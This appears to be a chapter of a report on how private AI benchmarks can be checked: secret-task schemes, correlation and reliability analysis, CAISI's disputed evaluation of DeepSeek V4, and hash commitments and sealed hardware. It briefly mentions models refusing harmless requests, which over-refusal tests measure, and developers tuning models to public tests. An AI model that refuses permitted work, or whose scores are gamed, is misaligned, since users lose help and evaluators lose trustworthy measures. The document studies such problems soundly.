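Cruz and Aji propose keeping benchmark tasks secret until shortly after the results are announced, then publishing them in full. In their LLM Olympiad, modeled on contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, outside contributors would submit tasks and a committee would choose among them. Developers would know the rules and scoring in advance, but not the tasks or even their types. They would commit to a fixed version of each model, and the organizers would then run all the models on the same software. Two to four weeks after the results, the organizers would publish the tasks, the scoring code and the testing software.

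Once the tasks were released, anyone could check the coverage and answer keys behind a score that models had earned without seeing the questions. But this check would come late, because the proposed schedule runs about four or five months from the call for tasks to their release. Cruz and Aji would be satisfied with one event a year, while developers release new frontier models every few months. Later models could have trained on the published tasks, so they would need a new test.

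The coverage might also be thin. The proposed pilot would have 5 to 10 types of task with 100 to 500 items each, for a total of up to 5,000 items, enough to measure performance on each type quite precisely. But adding items of the same type doesn't broaden coverage, so as a sample of everything language models do, the pilot's size is closer to 10 than to 5,000. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the ranking might depend on which abilities the committee happened to include. They suggest coverage targets and separate scores for each task, and they describe good tasks as the scarce resource. Contributors would have to keep their work secret and, under the simplest version of the rules, couldn't enter a model themselves. The organizers would also need to hold back some unused items for the following year.

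*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a community-run test that would retire and replace a fixed fraction of its questions in every round. The organizers could publish retired questions but never use them for scoring again. They would also reveal a random subset of questions for other participants to check. The limits in the table above would apply to that subset if it was really drawn at random. Cryptography can help prove that nobody changed the questions before revealing them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that PeerBench would take more effort at the start than an ordinary benchmark.

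Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and four rounds a year. Replacing a fifth of the questions each round would take 800 new ones a year, while replacing all of them would take 4,000. Keeping the other questions also makes it easier to compare scores between rounds. But if the oldest questions are always replaced first, each one stays in use for five rounds, so a leaked question could inflate scores for more than a year.

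MLCommons is building a system of this kind for AILuminate, though it plans to keep the prompts private. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), the consortium needs reserve prompts, a large pool of trained contributors and a record of who wrote each prompt and why. It also needs agreements with model providers, because thousands of requests for dangerous information would otherwise trigger their abuse detection. Whenever prompts enter or leave the test, the system will recalculate the balance between the twelve hazard categories and request new prompts to fill any gaps. This should keep the published shares accurate as the prompts change.

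The rule for retiring items matters as much as the rule for choosing examples. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when they stop distinguishing between models, for instance because nearly every model now handles them safely. If it published only those prompts, readers might conclude that the whole test was too easy. Retired items are more representative of the test if the tester picks them at random or publishes a complete old version, as the College Board did.

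## Comparing a private score with other tests and with real outcomes

Outsiders can also learn about a hidden test from its published scores. Suppose the tester has released scores for 40 models on the law firm's hidden benchmark. The firm can look up the same models' scores on public tests and see which of those tests the hidden one most resembles. It can also check whether high-scoring models go on to do good legal work.

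### Agreement with similar and dissimilar tests

If the hidden test measures legal skill, models that do well on it should also do well on public legal tests. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. The scores should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities, which psychologists call discriminant evidence. If the hidden test ranked models more like a math test than like any other legal test, there would be some reason to doubt that it measures legal skill.

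Interpreting these comparisons requires a theory of how closely two abilities should be related. Legal work involves reasoning, so without such a theory, a correlation of 0.6 between the hidden legal test and a math test could be reassuring or worrying. This kind of theory, called a nomological network, can also specify which abilities should be unrelated, such as reasoning and emotional intelligence in Freiesleben's example.

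The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores, and that correlations can't establish this. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would produce the predicted correlations, so a test whose scores don't show them has a problem on either view.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied 56 public benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight benchmarks with saturated scores or formatting problems, they compared the model rankings from each pair of remaining benchmarks.

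One benchmark they questioned was BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The correlation of BBQ's accuracy rankings with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. An outsider could have found this pattern from the scores alone, but would have needed to read the items to explain it.

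Comparing a benchmark with other tests can also support its claims. For example, developers designed over-refusal tests to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal tests miss. As expected, models that scored well on one kind of test tended to score badly on the other.

Labels were a poor guide for safety tests in general. Benchmarks of refusal or bias often agreed only weakly with others of the same name, and some pairs correlated negatively. Because "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made. But an outsider who knows only that a hidden test measures "bias" may not know which tendency it measures.

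Tests can also agree because they share a grading method. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, a shared grading method predicted agreement between two benchmarks, but a shared subject no longer did. The law firm would therefore want to know how the hidden test is graded before giving much weight to its agreement with another test.

None of the 56 benchmarks was private, because the study included only benchmarks with public items and scoring rules. But Desai and colleagues released their scores, so a private tester could run some of the same models on its hidden items and publish the correlations without revealing anything about the items.

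### How measurement error limits a correlation

Even two tests of exactly the same ability won't agree perfectly, because each score includes some chance error. A test's reliability is the correlation to expect between two equivalent versions of it. If the errors in two tests are independent, then

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation between their scores can be at most about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.8 would be close to that maximum. Dividing 0.8 by 0.85 gives 0.94, an estimate of the correlation between the two abilities once chance error is removed.

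A private tester can estimate reliability by splitting the hidden items into two halves and comparing the models' scores on each. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a split-half reliability of 0.98 for a benchmark with 25 ranked entries. But high reliability doesn't show that the items all measure one ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that professional testing standards call for separate evidence about a test's internal structure when people interpret a single total score.

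Reliability also depends on which models are compared. On a 200-item test, chance error is typically about 3.5 points. If the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 15² / (15² + 3.5²), or about 0.95. But the leading models are often close together, and if their true rates have a standard deviation of only two points, the reliability falls to about 0.25. Two such tests of the same ability would have an expected correlation of no more than 0.25. Weak agreement among the top models is therefore poor evidence that two tests measure different things.

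A correlation is also less certain when it is based on few models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares models' scores on AI agent benchmarks with their scores elsewhere, but some comparisons include only six or seven models, and the paper treats its margins of error as exploratory. If seven models give a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.97.

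### Why a high correlation barely identifies the domain

Comparing scores is difficult mainly because a model that does well on one test usually does well on most others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, a difference so small that it gives outsiders little help in working out what a hidden test covers.

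Desai and colleagues found much the same for tests of ability. Knowledge tests often agreed with reasoning tests as well as they did with other knowledge tests. The team also tried to predict models' individual answers. Giving each model one ability score for a pair of knowledge and reasoning tests worked about as well as giving it two.

Researchers often summarize this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In tests of people, this combination, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% for 19 language models on five well-known benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, though tasks from a single field should have more in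 common.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Differences in model size have a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in analyses of benchmark scores is often a stand-in for parameter count. When Kearns modeled size separately, using public leaderboard results, the dominant factor disappeared, and the resulting ability estimates predicted scores on new benchmarks better than those from an existing method. Outsiders can't easily do this for commercial models, because developers rarely publish parameter counts.

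The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four later models, by which time systems trained to reason at length had arrived. With so few later models, this is a hint at most. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component of borderline significance, which seems to combine strength at agent tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps math. The remaining components were no larger than noise would produce.

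To see what this means for the law firm, suppose a hidden legal test and a public math test each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Now suppose the hidden test has a correlation of 0.85 with a public legal test that is just as closely tied to general ability. That looks like strong convergent evidence, but most of it comes from general ability. The part left over is

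(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21

This is the partial correlation, which measures how the two legal tests are related among models of equal general ability. Even if the firm knew the correlations with general ability exactly, it would need results from about 90 models for a value of 0.21 to be two standard errors above zero.

If the same models do best at everything, a test with poor coverage will still point the firm to a good one. That is a reasonable assumption when choosing between an old model and a new one, or a small one and a large one. It is much weaker for the leading models, whose general ability is similar. Their particular strengths can then decide which is better for a given job, as they did for the two models in the software example.

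### When rankings survive a change of test

A ranking may carry over to new tasks even when the scores don't, as with the new photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, generalizes this point in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that benchmarks have mainly contributed rankings to science, because accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

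Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether image classifiers keep their ImageNet ranking on a very different dataset. They built a collection of 1,000 categories that didn't overlap with ImageNet's, using noisy web pictures that nobody had labeled by hand. They trained nine types of classifier from scratch on each collection, with the same limited budget for tuning. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the new collection, but the nine classifiers ranked in the same order on both.

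The result is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The nine designs span roughly a decade, so many of the gaps between them were large. All nine were trained on the same data for the same task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which Freiesleben wrote with Sebastian Zezulka, accepts the narrower conclusion that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better, but that its exact error rates are a poor guide to performance on other photographs.

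In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, not all trained on the same data, on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed on about 24% of pairs on average. The two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55 with each other, slightly below the average of 0.59 between math and medical benchmarks.

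Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had practiced certain kinds of task more than others had, so they trained every model on the same practice material for each benchmark before testing it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average rose to 0.76, which halves the share of reversed pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for GSM8K and MathQA using a method that needs no separate training set.

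Giving every model the same practice makes it fairer to compare what they could learn to do. That comparison is less relevant to a law firm that plans to use a commercial model without further training, because the firm benefits from whatever practice the developer has already given the model. Some commercial providers also make this extra training difficult. And a private tester would have to supply practice tasks, which would again let developers train for the test.

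Rankings can also change because of how a benchmark combines results from its tasks. Hardt warns in an essay that adding weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the percentage of head-to-head comparisons they win across three tasks. Model X beats Model Y on the first two and loses on the third, so X leads by 67% to 33%. The tester then adds two weak models that lose to Y on every task and beat X only on the third. X still wins 67% of its comparisons, but Y now wins 78% and takes first place. Averaging each model's scores would avoid this problem, so outsiders need to know which method a hidden benchmark uses.

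Public and hidden scores can agree much more closely when the same team writes both sets of tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* reports a τ of 0.87 between the public and hidden rankings of the 25 entries in the benchmark of AI teammates, which implies that about 20 of the 300 pairs are reversed. Scores on the two sets differ by 2.7 points on average, so the public tasks seem to be a good guide to the hidden ones. However, this agreement can't show that either set resembles the work people want done.

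A stable ranking could help the law firm choose between two models, but not decide whether the better one makes few enough mistakes to be worth using.

### Predicting real outcomes

The most direct check is to compare scores with results that people care about, which psychologists call criterion validity. For example, in 2019 the College Board published a study of more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges. SAT scores had a correlation of 0.51 with first-year grades, compared with 0.53 for high school grades. Using both raised the correlation to 0.61, so the SAT added information that high school grades didn't provide.

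These figures are corrected for the fact that colleges admit mostly students with good scores, a narrow range that lowers the correlation observed among those who enroll. A similar correction would matter for AI because buyers mainly try the leading models. A benchmark could look useless among those few models and still be good at separating them from the ones nobody bought.

Some AI studies compare one benchmark with others that are supposed to be closer to practical use. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) does this for tests of common sense. Models typically moved six or seven places between a common-sense ranking and the ranking on a later task, and the top three often changed. But the later tasks were also datasets, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with performance on real work.

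*BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a system that searches existing benchmarks for items that match a particular use. For many uses, model rankings on those items agreed poorly, and sometimes not at all, with rankings on a reference test. The researchers suspect that benchmarks define and grade the same skill differently. Small samples weren't the main reason, because the reference test's rankings stayed fairly stable when it was cut to the same size. A buyer who picks a hidden test by its description could likewise get rankings that disagree with those from another test of the same skill.

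Comparisons with real users and reviewers are rarer. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source software to review code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR had adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some good human work, but the agents could not revise their code after feedback, as a programmer normally would. The score therefore overstated how much of the code was ready to use, though it might still rank the agents correctly.

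A 2025 medical trial found a larger gap. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that could use any source. Newer models may be better at drawing out details that users forget to mention, but a test that gives the model a complete, well-written case doesn't measure that skill, whether its items are public or private.

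No tester appears to have published a study like the SAT's for a private AI benchmark, showing across many models that higher private scores go with more accepted code, better paid work or better results for users. Secrecy doesn't prevent such a study, since the College Board matches scores to grades without showing colleges the live questions. The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. The College Board had hundreds of thousands of students, while a law firm might try five or six models, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Several firms could pool their results if they tried different models and agreed on how to judge the work.

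## The dispute over the US government's private tests of DeepSeek V4

Comparing scores on private and public tests is most useful when they differ, as they did in the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model in April 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing center, had already evaluated earlier DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. On May 1, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. V4 came close to those models on most public tests but fell far behind on both private ones, so the estimate depends partly on tasks that outsiders can't read.

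### The scores on nine benchmarks

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
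| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| **Overall rating** | | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** | **999 ± 27** | **1260 ± 28** |

CAISI built PortBench, a test in which the model has to rewrite a working command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) in another programming language. CAISI averages the ARC-AGI-2 results differently from the ARC Prize Foundation, so V4's 46% isn't directly comparable with scores on the foundation's leaderboard.

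GPT-5.5 led V4 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. Its lead averaged only four points on six of the public tests. But the largest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as public. CAISI ran V4 on only some of these challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

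V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three math tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. A reader who saw only the other six tests would think the two models were about equally good.

### How the scores become one rating

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The chance that the model solves the task is

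P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, b, and the chance, P, rises as θ increases relative to b. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), are exp(θ − b). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is therefore exp(θ₁ − θ₂), however hard the task is.

Nobody observes θ or b directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. Suppose three tasks have known difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and a model solves two of them. Its estimated ability is about 1.1, because a model with that ability would solve two on average (0.96 + 0.75 + 0.29). The estimate is the same whichever two it solved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, calls this property the "sufficiency of sum scores". It keeps the method simple, but a model with an odd pattern of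 results, such as strong public scores and weak hidden ones, gets the same rating as a model with an ordinary pattern and the same total.

CAISI fitted the statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. Because every task has its own difficulty, the method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, such as GPT-5.4 mini, which has no ARC-AGI-2 score. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. If only the nine tests in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges would count for 20% each and PortBench for 10%, so V4's three worst results relative to GPT-5.5 would make up half of the total.

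The rating scale needs a small check before anyone converts it into odds. In May, CAISI described 200 points as a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task. In July, CAISI described 400 points as a tenfold increase. Under the July definition, 200 points multiply the odds by √10, or 3.16, so the May figure is just a rounded version. The odds ratio for a rating difference D is

10^(D / 400)

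GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead means its odds are about three times V4's. V4's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is small enough to be due to chance.

Fourteen times the odds can mean a large or small gap in percentage points, depending on how often V4 succeeds. GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks that V4 solves half the time, but it can gain fewer than five points on tasks that V4 already solves 95% of the time. The three math tests were too easy to show much of a gap between the models, so the close scores on them are weak evidence that V4 has caught up.

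This ceiling doesn't explain the other public scores as well. If all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were equally hard, a model with 14 times V4's odds of success would score almost 98%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81%. Tasks vary in difficulty, which narrows the gap between totals, but it would only lower 98% to 81% if most tasks were either so easy that both models nearly always succeed or so hard that both nearly always fail. It seems more likely that V4 is better at this test, relative to GPT-5.5, than its overall rating implies.

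### How the rating becomes eight months

To convert ratings into a time lag, CAISI plotted each model's rating against its release date and fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models. The July report defines a frontier model as one rated higher than every earlier model from its country. The lag is how long before V4's release the American models reached its level, which is the horizontal distance on the chart. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

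GPT-5 came out about six months before Opus 4.6, and their ratings differ by about 200 points, or roughly 33 points a month. At that rate, V4's margin of error of 28 points equals a little under a month of progress. That margin covers only the uncertainty in the fit, not the effect of choosing different benchmarks.

DeepSeek (2026) itself estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the frontier, based on standard reasoning tests where V4 scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On its internal tests of AI agents, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's published scores as putting V4 level with models that were only two months old, which is more generous than DeepSeek's own estimate and makes the disagreement look larger than it is. At 33 points a month, V4 would need a rating about 70 points higher to be six months behind, and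 about 165 points higher to be three months behind. Chance probably doesn't explain even the smaller difference, but a different mix of tests might.

ChinaTalk's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* (2026) also suggests that DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap was optimistic, saying the gap "feels further" than that. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers DeepSeek's figure broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

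### Tuning to public tests or a different mix of skills

One explanation for the pattern is that DeepSeek tuned V4 to well-known public tests, deliberately or by training on many similar problems. This fits the comparison with Opus 4.6 well. It fits the hacking challenges less well, since they are public and V4 did badly on them. However, a developer has little reason to tune for a test its customers don't follow, and DeepSeek's report doesn't feature the hacking challenges.

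GPT-5.4 mini's scores are a bigger problem for this explanation. It scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4's 74% and 44%. If V4's drop between the two tests suggests tuning, so does the drop for OpenAI's small model. Weaker models may simply fall further behind on PortBench.

PortBench also seems to require somewhat different skills from SWE-bench Verified. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified (87% to 81%) but lower on PortBench (61% to 78%). Both models are American, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. One model can be better than another at fixing reported faults in existing programs, which SWE-bench Verified tests, but worse at rewriting whole tools in a different programming language, which PortBench tests.

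Researchers could separate these explanations with two sets of new tasks. They could write new software repairs as difficult as those in SWE-bench Verified, as Scale AI did for grade-school math with GSM1k. If V4's score fell much more than GPT-5.5's on the new repairs, that would point to tuning. They could also build a public test of porting programs between languages. If V4 did as badly there as on PortBench, before any developer had time to train for the new test, the cause would be the type of work. Matching PortBench would be easier if CAISI published the benchmark's programming languages, the size of its tools and the share of each kind of task.

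### Whether the test settings held V4 back

CAISI ran V4 on servers it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum level of reasoning. To check for mistakes, it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence about PortBench, where V4 had to work as an agent over many steps inside CAISI's harness.

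According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, CAISI scored V4 at 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which also needs an agent, while DeepSeek reported 80.6%. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 on the test. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and limit on the amount of text. The same limits applied to the American models, so a lower score for V4 doesn't by itself imply a larger gap. But a limit can lower one model's score more than another's. PortBench allowed one million "weighted tokens", a measure that counts a model's output in full and discounts the text it reads, so a model that writes long chains of reasoning would run out sooner.

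Prompts can also affect scores. In July, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, for the math tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI could check whether settings explain V4's results on PortBench by rerunning the benchmark with a larger budget and with the harness DeepSeek recommends, then publishing the scores at each budget.

### The charge of bias and CAISI's safeguards

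ollin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, favored the explanation that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public benchmarks, but also offered a "less-charitable reading", in which American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The tester wouldn't have to falsify anything. An evaluator who notices and fixes bugs more readily when they affect some models than others will tilt the results, and ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

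There are reasons to ask about CAISI's motives. When NIST published the center's previous DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates", as quoted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI's parent department had thus taken a public position on which country's AI was better. The center now has a new name and a mission that includes ensuring US dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its leadership has also been unstable. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that one head was ousted after four days and another resigned after three months. Khanna also objected that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship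 in Chinese models. A center trying to embarrass Chinese developers would be unlikely to stop publishing such findings, so any political pressure on CAISI may not all be directed against those developers.

The complaint about reruns holds for PortBench but is too broad. ollin counted the hacking challenges as private, but CAISI calls them public. The ARC Prize Foundation can run the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without the government. Anyone can download V4 and repeat the seven public tests on exactly the same model, which isn't possible with a closed model that its developer may change or withdraw.

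CAISI's main safeguard was to commit to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It says it "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results", and it published all nine scores, including those on which V4 did well. If CAISI kept to that commitment, it could not have run 30 tests and reported the nine least favorable to DeepSeek. The commitment gives less protection against choosing types of test on which Chinese models were already known to struggle. The 2025 evaluation had found that earlier DeepSeek models lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks, so CAISI knew where to expect large gaps. It also had good reasons to test those skills, which matter for national security. CAISI was less careful in one of its charts than in the table, because the chart shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those of CAISI's own on which V4 lagged.

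The held-out tests were also better hidden from DeepSeek than from its American rivals. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers, so DeepSeek never received the questions. According to its July report, CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based APIs. There is no evidence that any developer trained on either test, but a leak would be more likely to help the American models. CAISI could check for one by holding some PortBench tasks in reserve, as Scale AI did with GSM1k.

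### Later evaluations and what CAISI has disclosed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested V4 on its own cyber tasks. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 matched Opus 4.5, a model released five months earlier, on 70 narrow tasks. V4 still matched it when UK AISI used a larger set of tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when new. UK AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models. These results support DeepSeek's estimate on short tasks and something closer to CAISI's on long ones, though only for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI also work together, so the British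 results are not a fully independent check.

CAISI's next major evaluation was more favorable to a Chinese model. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrow tasks. This is some evidence against a strong bias at CAISI. But the smaller overall lag may not mean that China was catching up, because the July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of the two held-out tests on which V4 had done badly. They do include the other, PortBench, and its results again conflicted with the developer's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that Opus 4.6 scored in May.

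Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They estimated the Moonshot model's overall cyber rating from one public benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, and warned that this rating was less certain than the others. In that assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. The difference is about three times the earlier report's standard error, and outsiders can investigate it because the tasks are public.

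Much less information is public about PortBench. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of the benchmark and a fuller account of its rating method. By early December, neither document was on NIST's list of the center's updates, although the list included an item on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The July report added that PortBench scores are the "maximum percentage of hidden test cases" that the rewritten program passes, but did not explain whether the maximum is over several attempts or within one. It is also unclear how these partial scores enter a rating model designed for tasks that are either right or wrong.

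The July report also gives standard errors, which offer a clue to PortBench's size. V4 scored 43.8%, with a standard error of 5.4 points. That average limits how much scores between 0 and 100% can vary from task to task, so if CAISI calculated the error from this variation in the usual way, PortBench has at most about 85 tasks. GPT-5.5 is clearly better at these tasks than V4, since the gap between their scores is almost six standard errors, but with so few tasks there is much more doubt about whether they represent software engineering in general.

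CAISI could answer part of the criticism without releasing any of those tasks by recalculating the lag without PortBench, and again without either held-out test. If V4 were still about eight months behind, the dispute over PortBench would matter little to the headline estimate. If the lag fell to four months, readers would know how much of the estimate depended on tests they can't inspect.

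## Sealed hardware, cryptographic commitments and auditors with access

Even if CAISI recalculated the lag without PortBench, outsiders would still have to take its word about the benchmark. They can't tell whether every model got the same tasks, whether a developer saw them beforehand, or whether the tasks are typical of software engineering. A cryptographic commitment can show that the tasks didn't change, and sealed hardware can keep developers from seeing them, but somebody has to read the tasks to find out what they cover.

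### Committing to a test before running it

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Before testing begins, the tester puts the items, answer keys and scoring rules into a file x, picks a long random value r, and publishes

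c = H(r, x)

where H is the hash function, applied to r and x joined together. After announcing the results, the tester publishes r and x. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with c. If the two match, the tester already had this exact file when it published c, so it can't have dropped 20 questions that a favored model got wrong or changed the answer key afterward. This proof works even for people who distrust the tester.

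The random value r stops people from guessing the file. An answer key for 20 yes/no questions has only about a million possible versions. If the tester hashed the key without r, a developer could hash every version in seconds and see which one matched.

Revealing the whole file ends the test's usefulness, but a tester can commit to the items in a way that lets it reveal them one at a time, using a structure called a Merkle tree. The tester hashes each item with its own random value, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. It publishes only that final hash. To reveal an item later, it publishes the item, its random value and the few hashes that link it to the final one. A test of 1,000 items needs about ten of these hashes, and the other items stay secret.

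A tester can also use this to show that it drew a random sample only once. If it publishes the final hash and announces that the next national lottery result will determine which 200 items it reveals, it can no longer change the test or choose the sample.

A tester could still cheat by committing to ten versions of a test and later opening only the one with the scores it liked, so it has to say in advance which commitment belongs to which round of testing. A commitment also proves nothing unless someone opens it, and opening a commitment to the items doesn't prove that the scores came from them. To prove that, the tester would have to commit to the models' responses and grades as well, before anyone knows which items the lottery will pick.

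Any evidence about a test's coverage has to come from the items the tester reveals, because the commitment provides none. If four-fifths of a general legal test consists of court filings, the hash will match just as it would for a balanced test.

### A sealed test of Gemini

Commitments don't stop a developer from reading questions that arrive through its API. The tester could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over a commercial model's weights (the numbers that training produced). On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had tried a way around this problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

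The pilot used an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new temporary key, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

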